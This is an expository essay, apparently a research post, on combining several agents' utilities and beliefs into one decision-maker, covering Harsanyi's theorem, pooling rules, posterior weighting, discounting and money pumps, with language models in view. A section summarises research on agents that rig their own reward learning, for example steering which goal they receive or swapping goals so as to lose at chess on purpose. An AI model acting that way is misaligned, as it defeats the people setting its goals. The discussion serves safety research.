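Both agents accept whenever c is below 0.8. For the group to accept whenever both agents do, (2p − 1)(2w − 1) must be at least 0.8. If p lies between the agents' own probabilities, 2p − 1 lies between −0.8 and 0.8, so 2w − 1 must be 1 or −1. The group then has either p = 0.9 and w = 1, which makes it identical to agent 1, or p = 0.1 and w = 0, which makes it identical to agent 2.

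### Agreement for opposite reasons

According to Mongin, most economists who have discussed the conflict would keep expected utility for the group and give up the Pareto principle. He gives a separate reason to give up the principle, which doesn't depend on how rational the group should be. In one of his examples, a poor country with old traditions is deciding whether to build a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to sweep away their way of life, which they see as backward. The rest want it because they expect it to bring a little convenience and leave their way of life intact. Everybody favours the bridge, but if either group is right about its effects, the other will be disappointed.

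Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. An observer who decides on the citizens' behalf needs a reason to prefer the bridge, but the only reasons available are the citizens' own, which contradict each other. Their agreement therefore doesn't oblige the observer to build the bridge or to reject it.

Gilboa and colleagues illustrate the same point with a duel. Two gentlemen each assign a utility of 1 to winning, −5 to losing and 0 to not dueling, and each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win, so both want to fight. If they had similar beliefs, at least one would back down. Gilboa and colleagues replace the Pareto principle with a weaker one, which applies only when the members agree on the probabilities that matter for both options. They prove that a group of expected-utility maximizers satisfies this principle if and only if the group's utility is a linear combination of the members'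 utilities and its probability is a linear combination of their probabilities. The proof for probabilities proceeds much like the sketch of Harsanyi's theorem above, with lists of the members' probabilities for an event in place of lists of expected utilities.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, suggest another test, which counts a unanimous preference only if some single belief could justify it for everyone. When people trade because their tastes differ, nobody has to be wrong, but if they trade because their beliefs are incompatible, somebody is probably mistaken. The gamble on E fails the test because agent 1 gains only if the probability of E is above 0.55, and agent 2 only if it is below 0.45.

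This reply seems right for a mixture whose utilities are on a common scale. Whether or not E happens, one agent loses what the other wins and both pay the fee, so the system has a net loss however confident the agents are.

Even shared probabilities can mislead a group when its members have private information. In an example that Mongin uses against averaging beliefs, two people each draw a ball, with replacement, from an urn of mostly black balls and a few white ones. Each sees only their own ball. If the chance of white is 0.1, somebody who has drawn a white ball gives a probability of 0.1 that the total number of white balls drawn is even, because the other ball would have to be white too. If both people answer 0.1, any average of their answers is also 0.1. But an observer who knows the set-up can infer that both balls were white, so the total is certainly even. *Bayesian social aggregation*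 makes the related criticism that the restricted principle can commit a group to a preference that all its members would drop if they shared what they know.

Restricting the Pareto principle also works only because the members are expected-utility maximizers. *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* (Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud, 2007) considers agents who have a range of probabilities and judge each option by its worst expected utility within that range. Suppose two such agents have no idea which of two events will occur. Agent 1 prefers prize y, agent 2 prefers prize x, and each assigns utility 1 to the preferred prize and 0 to the other. An option that gives x in one event and y in the other is worth 0 to each agent, because each judges it by the event that gives the less preferred prize. Any weighted sum of their values is therefore 0. But a group utility that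 gives the agents equal weight is 0.5 for either prize, so a group that also judged by the worst case would value the option at 0.5. The two calculations agree only if one agent has all the weight.

Groups with ranges of probabilities do better if they can leave some options unranked. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) builds on a 2016 result by Danan and colleagues, who applied the Pareto principle only where tastes are shared. Under this restriction, the group's utility is still a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and each probability in the group's range must be a weighted average of probabilities that its members consider possible.

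### Updating an averaged belief

An averaged belief may also respond wrongly to evidence. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) extends the duel to three possibilities: the first gentleman is stronger, the second is stronger, or the second has a better weapon. The first gentleman assigns them probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.1, and the second assigns 0.15, 0.15 and 0.7. In this version the second gentleman doesn't mind dying, and the group's utility is 0.5 if the first wins and −2 if the second wins. Both then learn that neither has a better weapon.

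| How the group forms its new belief | First is stronger | Second is stronger | Group's expected utility of a duel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the old beliefs, then update | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Update each belief, then average | 0.72 | 0.28 | −0.19 |
| Geometric mean, in either order | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

With ordinary averaging, whether the group favours a duel depends on the order of the steps. The geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities together, takes the square root and rescales the results to sum to 1, has no such problem. Dietrich proves that this is general. If a group responds continuously to its members' preferences and respects their unanimous indifference whenever they share all their beliefs, it can maximize expected utility and update by Bayes' rule only by averaging utilities arithmetically and beliefs geometrically. (The theorem doesn't cover the case of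 exactly two possible states.)

This doesn't rule out a posterior-weighted mixture, even though such a mixture averages beliefs arithmetically, because Dietrich's example keeps the gentlemen's weights equal after the news, and Bayes' rule wouldn't. The first gentleman had given a probability of 0.9 to there being no better weapon and the second only 0.3, so the news moves the odds from 1:1 to 3:1 in favor of the first. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the average of the updated beliefs is 0.75 × 0.944 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.83, which agrees with the first row of the table. Dietrich notes that ordinary averaging still fails if the weights depend on the members' current preferences, but posterior weights depend instead on how well each member predicted the evidence.

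Posterior weights thus correct the beliefs. But if the same weights multiply the utilities, the news also changes the group's utility function. The utility of a win for the first gentleman rises from 0.5 to 0.75, although nobody has learned anything about how good it is.

### Two ways to mix noisy agents

So far, each component agent has always taken its best option. A language model produces probabilities, so it may be more natural to think of agents that usually take their best option and sometimes take another. A softmax agent with inverse temperature β chooses option x with probability proportional to e^(β·u(x)). The higher β is, the more often the agent picks its best option.

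Suppose both agents in the running example are softmax agents with β = 10. Agent 1 then picks A 88 percent of the time, C 12 percent of the time, and B almost never. Agent 2 does the same with A and B swapped. We can mix them arithmetically (linear pooling), by taking the weighted average of their probabilities, or geometrically (logarithmic pooling), by raising each agent's probability to the power of its weight, multiplying the results, and rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1.

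| Mixture at equal weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| Geometric | 4.5% | 4.5% | 91% |

The geometric mixture is itself a softmax agent, and its utility function is the averaged one. When we raise e^(β·uᵢ(x)) to the power wᵢ and multiply across agents, the exponents add:

e^(β·w₁·u₁(x)) · … · e^(β·wₙ·uₙ(x)) = e^(β·U(x))

The agents' rescaling factors are the same for every option, so they cancel. As β grows, this mixture approaches the averaging rule.

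The arithmetic mixture adds exponentials instead of exponents, and in general no single utility function reproduces the result across menus, though we can always find one that fits a single menu. This is because the mixture's odds between two options can change with what else is on the menu, while a softmax agent's odds stay the same. With all three options available, the mixture picks C about 0.27 times as often as A. If we remove B, agent 2 switches to C, and the mixture picks C about 1.27 times as often as A. As β grows, this mixture approaches the draw-once rule's behaviour on a single menu.

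Inverse temperatures also provide a common scale of a sort. If the agents have different values of β, the exponents contain wᵢ·βᵢ·uᵢ(x), so an agent that chooses more decisively has more influence. With β at 50 for agent 1 and 10 for agent 2, the geometric mixture makes A about 2.7 times as probable as C, just as multiplying agent 1's utilities by 5 made the averaging rule pick A. It is doubtful that decisiveness should count for this much, since an agent may choose decisively because it is confident in its preferences, even if little is at stake for it.

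If exactly one of the agents is writing the text, and the weights are the probabilities of each being the writer, then by Bayes' rule the arithmetic mixture gives the correct forecast of the next choice. The geometric mixture gives C a probability of 91 percent, although each possible writer would choose it only 12 percent of the time. A good predictor of the agents is therefore a different system from a maximizer of their averaged utility.

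### Who gains from pooling

A neural network need not combine its parts the way Bayesian prediction would. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that most networks end by computing a score for each output and applying softmax. If the scores are sums of contributions from several parts, the network pools those parts geometrically. Their analysis covers one step of text generation. Pooling each token this way generally isn't the same as pooling whole answers, because the network rescales the probabilities at every step.

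Lee and colleagues treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and define its utility for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. For a softmax agent, this is β·u(x) minus a constant, which is the agent's own utility, rescaled and shifted. For other systems the definition is harder to justify, because it treats what an agent predicts as what it wants. Lee and colleagues then ask when every agent expects more utility from the pooled distribution than from its own.

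They prove that arithmetic pooling can't make one agent better off without making another worse off, and explain that it amounts to choosing a dictator at random. When outcomes come from agent j's distribution, no agent has a higher expected log probability than agent j. An arithmetic pool therefore gives each agent at most the average of what the agents expect under their own distributions. The agent that expected the most can't gain from pooling, and it loses if the distributions differ.

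When there are only two outcomes, geometric pooling can't benefit everyone either, because the pooled probability lies between the agents' own and so can't move in a direction that suits them both. With three or more outcomes, geometric pooling can benefit everyone, for example when two agents share a favourite but have different second choices.

| | Shared favourite | Agent 1's second choice | Agent 2's second choice | Agent 1's expected log probability |
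|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone | 90% | 9% | 1% | −0.36 |
| Agent 2 alone | 90% | 1% | 9% | |
| Geometric pool | 93.75% | 3.125% | 3.125% | −0.32 |
| Arithmetic pool | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.45 |

Agent 1 gains from the geometric pool because the shared favourite becomes more likely, which outweighs the loss on its second choice. Agent 2 gains equally, by symmetry.

Lee and colleagues prove that for some sets of agents, no positive weights make every agent better off, and that an agent may gain from joining a pool while its own subagents lose. In the running example with β = 10, each agent expects a utility of 0.98 when it acts alone, 0.77 from the geometric mixture and 0.54 from the arithmetic one, so neither would give up sole control to join a pool. But if they must share control, both prefer the geometric mixture, and Harsanyi's Pareto principle concerns only the options available to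 the group.

We also can't identify the agents in a geometric pool from its behavior. Lee and colleagues show that any distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability can be written as a geometric pool of any number of different agents. As we saw earlier, choices between lotteries reveal the utilities and weights in an arithmetic mixture of expected-utility maximizers. But a geometric pool's choices depend only on the averaged utility, so an observer can't distinguish a pool of two agents from a single agent with that utility function.

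### Fairness and the product of utilities

Suppose only A and B are available and the weights are equal. The averaging rule gives A, B and a coin toss between them the same score, 0.5. Many people would say the coin toss is better, because it gives each agent a chance. Peter Diamond raised this objection to Harsanyi in 1967. In its familiar version, two people want an object they can't divide. Greaves cites the objection as a reason to doubt that a ranking of what is better overall must obey expected utility theory.

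A group that agrees with Diamond violates independence. Independence requires a group that is indifferent between A and B to remain indifferent when each is mixed half and half with B. Mixing A with B gives the coin toss, and mixing B with B gives B, so a group that satisfies independence can't prefer the toss to B.

One rule that does favor the toss is to multiply the agents' expected utilities instead of adding them. It comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, where each utility measures a party's gain over what it would get if bargaining failed. Here we assume both agents would get 0 in that case.

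| Option | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.64 |

A product can favour a lottery over each of its prizes because it multiplies one agent's expectation by another's, as *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* explains.

With unequal weights, we raise each agent's expected utility to the power of its weight before multiplying. If agent 1 has weight w and only A and B are available, the best lottery picks A with probability w. The draw-once rule also produces this lottery, but it doesn't rank it above any other. When C is added and w = 0.9, the product rule instead chooses the earlier coin toss between A and C, which dominates the draw. The product rule satisfies the Pareto principle in such cases, so by Harsanyi's theorem it must break one of the axioms of expected utility, and it breaks independence.

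The product rule also needs no common scale. Multiplying all of agent 1's utilities by 5 multiplies every product by 5 and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the rule does need an agreed fallback to set each agent's zero point. If we add 1 to all of agent 2's utilities, A's product rises to 1 while B's stays at 0, so they are no longer tied. Even an agent with a very small weight can also veto an option, because any option with an expected utility of 0 for that agent has a product of 0.

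Whether fairness should matter to a mixture depends on what the component agents are. In an example from online discussions of AI safety, two AI systems consider merging. One wants most of the universe made into paperclips, the other wants it made into staples, and only one can succeed. A merged system that added their utilities would pursue whichever goal had slightly better odds, so the system with the other goal would refuse to merge. Both might agree to toss a coin and build a maximizer for the winner, which is the draw-once rule.

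If the agents are instead hypotheses about what one user wants, there is nobody to be unfair to. At most one hypothesis is right, and a coin toss between A and B gives the user the same chance of a good result as picking A. Diamond's objection is therefore no reason for the system to depart from averaging.

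## Keeping to a plan as the weights change

Averaging makes a mixture an expected-utility maximizer as long as its weights stay fixed. When evidence changes the weights, the averaged utility function changes too, and the system may no longer prefer the plan it made. A system is dynamically consistent if it later carries out the plan it judged best earlier, provided nothing unforeseen has happened. But permanently fixing the weights also makes the system depart from its plan when the component agents have different beliefs.

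### A bet on the colour of a cake

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a robot that acts for two people, Alice and Bob, called its principals. They are about to receive a cake. The robot can give it all to Alice, give it all to Bob, or cut it in half. Each of them gets utility 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green.

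If the robot plans to cut the cake in half, Alice and Bob each expect 20. If it plans to give the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second plan, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the bet. Let r be Alice's weight. Once the robot has seen the cake, whatever its colour, giving it all to Alice scores 30r, giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and cutting it in half scores 20.

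| Alice's fixed weight | What the robot does with a cake of either colour |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives it all to Bob |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Cuts it in half |
| Above 2/3 | Gives it all to Alice |

Before the cake arrives, a robot with equal weights therefore prefers the bet, by 27 to 20, but once the cake arrives it cuts the cake in half. Critch and Russell also check ties, where the robot could choose according to the colour. At r = 1/3 it is indifferent between cutting the cake and giving it all to Bob, but Alice then gets at most 20, which is less than she expected from the bet.

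With posterior weights, the robot settles the bet as planned. Alice assigned probability 0.9 to a red cake and Bob assigned 0.1, so if the weights start equal, seeing a red cake changes them to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving the cake to Alice then scores 27, cutting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. If the cake is green, Alice's and Bob's numbers swap, and the robot gives it to Bob. The robot would make the same choices for any starting weight on Alice between 2/11 and 9/11.

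The rule also doesn't enforce bets that nobody wanted. If Alice and Bob were each only 60 percent sure, each would expect 18 from the bet and prefer to share. A red cake would then move the weights to 0.6 and 0.4. Giving it all to Alice would score 18, less than splitting it, so the robot would cut it in half.

### One decision problem with a hidden coin toss

To prove this in general, Critch and Russell combine the two principals' problems into one. A weighted coin lands before the robot does anything, and the robot never sees it. If the coin lands heads, the world works as Alice believes and the robot's score is Alice's utility, while tails does the same with Bob's beliefs and utility. Their lemma is that a policy is Pareto-optimal for the two principals if and only if some weighting of the coin makes it the best policy for this single problem.

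The proof represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own beliefs. Because the robot may also choose between policies at random at the start, the points fill a convex polygon. Pareto-optimal policies lie on its upper-right edge, and every point on that edge has the highest weighted sum of the two coordinates for some pair of weights. This weighted sum is the policy's expected utility in the coin-toss problem.

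The best policy for a single decision problem is also best from each later step onwards, given what the robot has observed by then. When we apply this principle to the coin-toss problem, we find that at every step the robot must maximize

w₁·P₁(observations)·EU₁(action) + w₂·P₂(observations)·EU₂(action)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, Pⱼ(observations) is the probability that principal j gave to everything the robot has observed, and EUⱼ(action) is the action's expected utility according to principal j's updated beliefs. Dividing by w₁·P₁ + w₂·P₂ turns the multipliers into posterior weights. Each principal's influence must therefore grow or shrink with how well that principal's beliefs predicted the observations. If the two share all their beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, so the weights never change and the result reduces to Harsanyi's theorem.

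The formula takes the robot's own actions as given and doesn't count them as evidence. Alexander and colleagues' draw-once mixture does count them, because its past actions show which agent it has in effect drawn. An averaging mixture that also counted its own actions as evidence could raise an agent's weight just by acting as that agent would.

So a posterior-weighted average can be an expected-utility maximizer after all. Its states are pairs (j, s), where j is the component agent that is the right one and s is what happens in the world, and its utility function is

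U(j, s) = uⱼ(s)

This function never changes, because evidence changes only the probability of j. In the duel from the previous section, news about weapons seemed to raise the value of a win for the first gentleman from 0.5 to 0.75. In the new description, the value of a win to each gentleman is unchanged, and the news makes it more probable that the first gentleman's utilities are the ones that count. The agents' utilities must stay on one common scale throughout, because rescaling an agent's utilities partway through has the same effect as changing its weight.

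### Whether the hidden variable is real

The phrase "the right one" needs explaining. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the work, describes the hidden variable as a fiction. The variable ties a claim about how the world works to a claim about whose utilities ought to count, which many people would call a confusion. Predicting the colour of a cake correctly doesn't make Alice's hunger matter more. Critch adds that if a person behaved this way, the shift in priorities might feel to them like finding the answer to a moral question.

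For Alice and Bob, the justification is that they agreed to the policy in advance, but this leaves some gaps. Whoever loses the bet has a reason to back out, and Critch and Russell say the benefits depend on the principals still honouring the contract when that happens. Critch and Russell also assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and continue to disagree. If Bob had seen something relevant that Alice hadn't, Alice might want to learn from him before betting against him. Pareto-optimality also doesn't determine the starting weights, since a robot that served Alice alone would be Pareto-optimal too.

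The bet also fails Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler's no-betting test. Alice gains from it only if the probability of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3, so no single belief could justify the bet for both. Someone who objects to spurious unanimity could reasonably have the robot cut the cake.

These doubts mostly disappear when the component agents are hypotheses about one person. In the restaurant example, the person either ate meat or didn't, so shifting weight towards the vegetarian's utilities was ordinary learning. For a language model, the hidden variable would be which character is right for the context. That has a definite answer when the context is half of a document by one author, but in an open-ended chat it is harder to say what would make one character the right one.

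### Agents who discount the future differently

A mixture can also break its plans when its agents agree about every fact but discount the future at different rates. Suppose a patient agent multiplies a utility by 0.9 for each year of delay and an impatient agent multiplies it by 0.5. The agents have equal weights, and the mixture must choose between a utility of 10 and a utility of 14 one year later.

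| When the mixture compares them | Value of the 10 | Value of the 14 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years before the 10 is due | 3.11 | 3.83 | Wait |
| When the 10 is due, with fixed weights | 10 | 9.8 | Take the 10 |
| When the 10 is due, with adjusted weights | 10 | 12.3 | Wait |

From five years away, the impatient agent cares very little about either option, because 0.5⁵ is only 0.03, so the patient agent's preference for waiting in effect decides the choice. When the 10 is due, the impatient agent cares a great deal, and its preference for taking the 10 prevails. Neither agent's preference has changed.

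We can restore the plan by multiplying each agent's weight by its accumulated discount. After five years the discounts are 0.9⁵ = 0.590 and 0.5⁵ = 0.031, which give weights of about 0.95 and 0.05. Waiting is then worth 14 × (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5), or about 12.3.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, used a similar example to introduce a much more pessimistic result. They proved that if people discount at different rates, any way of combining their utilities that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't simply follow one person must be time-inconsistent. Weighted sums are always biased towards the present. In their laboratory experiments, subjects chose payments on behalf of other people with different discount factors. Three quarters of the subjects were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2 percent were time-consistent.

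The adjusted weights look like a counterexample. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, explain the conflict by separating three properties.

- Time consistency: a plan that is best today is still best tomorrow.
- Time invariance: the system ranks future prospects in the same way at every date, counting the years from that date.
- Stationarity: at any one date, pushing two prospects back by the same amount leaves their ranking unchanged.

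Any two of these imply the third. According to Millner and Heal, what Jackson and Yariv call time consistency is really time invariance and stationarity combined. A mixture of agents with different discount factors can't be stationary, so it has to give up either time invariance or time consistency. If it gives up time invariance, it can keep its plans. Millner and Heal prove that a weighted sum does so if and only if agent i's weight after t years is proportional to

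wᵢ·βᵢᵗ

where wᵢ is the starting weight and βᵢ is the yearly discount factor.

They make the same complaint about the experiment. The planners chose between, for example, 105 now and 160 one period later, and also between the same amounts with both postponed by one period. Switching between those two questions violates stationarity, but to find out whether somebody breaks plans, an experimenter has to let the first period pass and then ask again.

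Whether the weights ought to move in this way is a separate question. Millner and Heal imagine identical twins who inherit a fortune at 60. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient, and a planner gives them equal shares. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her share. A planner with fixed weights would look only at the future, take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. They think most people would find this unfair and would prefer a planner who remembers what Ada has already enjoyed. They are more sympathetic to fixed weights when a country extracts oil over many generations, because different people decide in each period. A mixture with the same component agents throughout is more like the twins. Still, the adjustment is severe, since after ten years the odds in favour of the patient agent are about 357:1, even if the impatient agent has received nothing in the meantime.

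Bayes' rule does not usually make this adjustment. In the example, nobody learned anything during the five years, so the posterior weights are still equal and the mixture takes the 10. With posterior weights, the mixture keeps to the plan only if the discounting reflects a risk that the mixture is learning about.

Peter Sozou described such a case in 1998. Suppose future rewards matter less because they may disappear before they arrive, at a constant but unknown rate. The component agents are then hypotheses about this rate. In our example, the patient agent thinks a prize has a 90 percent chance of surviving each year, and the impatient agent thinks it has a 50 percent chance. The probability that the prizes last five years is 0.59 under the patient agent's hypothesis and 0.03 under the impatient agent's. If they do last, Bayes' rule gives the agents weights of 0.95 and 0.05, which are the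 weights needed to keep to the plan.

Averaging over unknown discount rates makes distant rewards lose value more slowly than they would at any fixed rate. If the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average discount after time t is 1/(1 + kt), the hyperbolic curve that *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* attributes to Sozou's model. Weitzman (2001) applied the same idea to public investment in *Gamma Discounting*. He surveyed 2,160 economists about the right discount rate and found that their disagreement made the effective rate for society fall significantly over time, even if each economist believed the rate was constant.

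Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, point out that Sozou's model predicts people will keep to their plans, even though a curve like this is often taken as a sign that they won't. Somebody who planned to finish a tax return on 1 April, and finds the task still there as the date approaches, should now expect it to persist and be even more determined not to put it off.

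Dasgupta and Maskin's own model does produce a switch, but a sensible one. A blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, whose fruit is richer but usually ripens later. Either may ripen early, and at first this chance helps make the blackberries the better bet. As time passes and nothing ripens, the chance shrinks. This lowers the expected value of watching the blackberries more, and eventually the bird does better by switching to the raspberries. A bird that understood this could have planned the switch from the start, and a change of preference breaks a plan only when the plan didn't provide for it.

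### Changes the mixture can foresee

Critch and Russell's theorem gives a test for any shift in the weights. When the agents discount alike, the odds between two of them should change only by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to whatever has just happened. The running example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose the mixture has equal weights today and will choose tomorrow. Today C scores 0.8 and A and B score 0.5 each, but if the weights move to 0.9 and 0.1 by tomorrow, the leading agent's favourite will score 0.9 and beat C.

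| What moves the weights overnight | Best plan today | Choice tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| A clue that points to one agent with 9:1 odds | A or B, depending on the clue | A or B, depending on the clue |
| A drift that always takes agent 1 to 0.9 | C | A |
| A fair coin that takes agent 1 to 0.9 or 0.1 | C | A on heads, B on tails |

The plan to follow whichever agent the clue supports is worth 0.9 today, so the mixture plans to do what it will later prefer. The drift is different because the mixture can foresee that it will take A tomorrow, and by today's weights it would give something up to have A removed from the menu.

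Posterior weights can't drift like this. Under the mixture's own probabilities, the average of tomorrow's possible weights always equals today's weight, because today's weight should already include any predictable shift. In the clue example, agent 1's weight moves to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, which averages 0.5.

The coin also moves agent 1's weight to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chances, but it breaks the plan. Both agents know that the coin is fair, so they assign heads the same probability and the odds between them shouldn't move. If the odds do move, each agent expects 0.5 from the resulting choice, whereas C would have given each of them 0.8. Keeping to a plan therefore requires weights that stay the same on average, but that isn't enough. The weights must also change only in response to evidence, and by the right amount.

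Real language models may update by the wrong amount, since Bigelow and colleagues found that these models underweight repeated examples. Suppose the evidence should raise the odds for agent 1 to 16:1 but raises them only to 1:1. A mixture that plans with the correct probabilities plans to choose A after this evidence, but then chooses C.

### Changes the mixture can steer

Worse problems arise when the mixture's own actions affect its weights. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what to value while acting on what they have learned so far. In its main example, a child is deciding between banking and medicine and will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking is easier to do well in, so it gives a reward of 10 if banking turns out to be the child's goal, while medicine gives a reward of only 1 if medicine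 does.

The child can ask either parent. Whether this counts as learning depends on what the child believes about their answers.

- If the parents are sure to agree, the answer reveals a fact that was settled beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable.
- If the parents answer independently, each with even odds, asking either one gives banking a 50 percent chance. The child can't push the expected result in either direction, which makes the process unriggable, but the choice of parent can still change the answer.
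- If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child picks a goal by picking a parent. The process is riggable.

A riggable process can lead an agent to accept a loss by every standard it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's score by 1, whichever goal the child ends up with. Asking her and becoming a banker scores 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father and becoming a doctor scores 1, so the child asks the mother. But the child knew her answer in advance, and by both the banker's goal and the doctor's, this choice is worse by 1 than becoming a banker without the penalty. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions makes the best policy give up reward with certainty. This never happens with an unriggable process.

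They also trained simple agents on a small grid, where the agent could walk to either parent, to a pile of money or to a stethoscope, and lost 0.1 per step. They defined the correct goal as whatever the mother would say. When she was certain to say "banker", the agent walked over to hear it before collecting the money and scored 9.5, although going straight to the money would have scored 9.9. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them to stay undecided and took the money, which it valued at 4.9 but which was worth −0.1 under the correct goal. When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected 5.2 but averaged 2.45 under the correct goal, compared with 5.0 for an agent that asked the mother.

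A chess example shows that being unriggable isn't enough. A coin toss decides which colour the agent plays, and the agent is supposed to win with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The swap leaves each goal's chance at 50 percent, but losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

Strictly speaking, these agents keep to their plans, because they score each history by the goal they will have at its end, which amounts to maximizing one function of whole histories. As with Shah's construction, this function covers the system's own actions, so maximizing it can involve asking a pointless question. A system that judged plans by its current weights wouldn't pay to ask the mother. At 50/50, it would value the money at 5 and the stethoscope at 0.5, so it would plan to take the money. But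 if it then happened to pass the father, it would switch to the stethoscope, even though it had known all along what he would say. So when the weights respond to something other than evidence, a system either steers the weights or drops its plans.

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to tie the goal to something the agent can't affect. An agent told to pursue the goal that somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. If the instruction instead refers to what the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, forging the note doesn't change the goal. On the grid, this meant giving the agent the goal that its mother would have stated if asked. Similarly, the agent can't steer the weights of a posterior-weighted mixture if they are probabilities of a fact that was settled before it acted. The drawback is a loss of flexibility, since Armstrong and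 colleagues expect that any process that lets people change the agent's goals while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

### Following the favourite agent

Averaging needs a common scale. Philosophers have studied whether an agent can keep to its plans without one, in the case of a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The theories correspond to the component agents, and the person's confidence in each theory is its weight. Under one proposal, My Favourite Theory, the person does whatever the most probable theory recommends. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) argues that this rule prescribes consistent choices over time without comparing one theory's values with another's, but Gustafsson later found a counterexample.

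In Gustafsson (2022), *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, a person starts out equally confident in two theories, T1 and T2, and is about to read a new argument that will favour one of them. The person will then choose between going up and going down, and the values of these options depend on which theory the argument favours.

| | Up, according to T1 | Up, according to T2 | Down, according to both |
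|---|---|---|---|
| The argument favours T1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| The argument favours T2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Suppose the argument raises confidence in the favoured theory to 0.6. My Favourite Theory then recommends going up in both cases. If T1 is true, the argument favours T1 with probability 0.6, so the plan's expected value by T1's standard is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The calculation for T2 is the same. Going down in both cases is worth 4 by either standard. The person therefore follows a plan that both theories rank below another available plan, and showing this doesn't require comparing T1's units with T2's.

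Gustafsson shows that other rules fail in the same way, including the top-choice rule, which this literature calls My Favourite Option. Rescaling each theory's values to the same range on every menu also fails, because it makes T1's difference of 1 between up and down equal to T2's difference of 3.

| Rule | Expected value by either theory's standard |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory or top-choice | 3.4 |
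| Draw a theory after reading the argument | 3.64 |
| Draw a theory beforehand and keep to it | 3.7 |
| Average the values as they stand | 4 |

The example may seem contrived because the stakes depend on the argument. Gustafsson has a longer version in which a separate chance event determines the stakes. My Favourite Theory still does worse by both standards, with 5.3 against 6 at the same level of confidence.

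Another objection concerns the 0.6. The truth of a moral theory presumably has no effect on what philosophers publish, so perhaps each outcome of the reading should have a probability of 0.5, whichever theory is true. Gustafsson answers that this would count against averaging as well, and gives a case where it does. This is because, as with the fair coin, if the argument were equally likely to favour T1 whether or not T1 was true, it would be no evidence for T1, and the person's confidence shouldn't change.

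One could also make a plan at the start and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. Before the argument appears, neither theory recommends going up in both cases, so a resolute follower of My Favourite Theory would avoid the dominated plan. Gustafsson objects that this means ignoring new moral evidence, and he sees no reason to privilege the time of planning over later times. The second objection has less force against a designer who fixes a system's policy before running it.

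Averaging avoids the trap without requiring resoluteness, even if the common scale is incorrect. If we multiply all of T1's values by 5, the averaging rule goes up when the argument favours T1 and down when it favours T2. That plan is worth 4.6 by T1's original standard and only 2.8 by T2's, which is a poor result by T2's standard, but no other plan is better by both. Gustafsson regards any particular exchange rate between theories as arbitrary, but he thinks averaging may still be the best approach available, because even an arbitrary rate rules out dominated plans as long as it stays fixed.

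## When a mixture can be made to lose for certain

Some of the plans in the previous section were worse than an available alternative by every agent's standard, but only in expectation. A money pump makes the loss certain, because the system pays for a series of trades and ends up with what it had at the start. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays a dean $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the professor has the original contract and is $60 poorer. A trader can exploit the top-choice rule in the same way whenever its agents' votes form a cycle. The redraw rule can be exploited with as few as two agents and without a cycle.

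### Paying to swap back and forth

Suppose agent 1 gives A utility 1 and B utility 0, agent 2 gives them the opposite values, and both lose 0.01 utility for each dollar lost. The system holds B, and a trader repeatedly offers to swap the system's item for the other one, charging $1 per swap. Under the redraw rule, the system refuses until it draws agent 1, who pays to swap B for A. It then refuses until it draws agent 2, who pays to swap A for B. The system now holds B again and has $2 less.

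If agent 1 has weight w, the swap to A takes 1/w offers on average and the swap back takes 1/(1 − w).

| Weights | Average number of offers in a round trip |
|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 6.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 11.1 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 101 |

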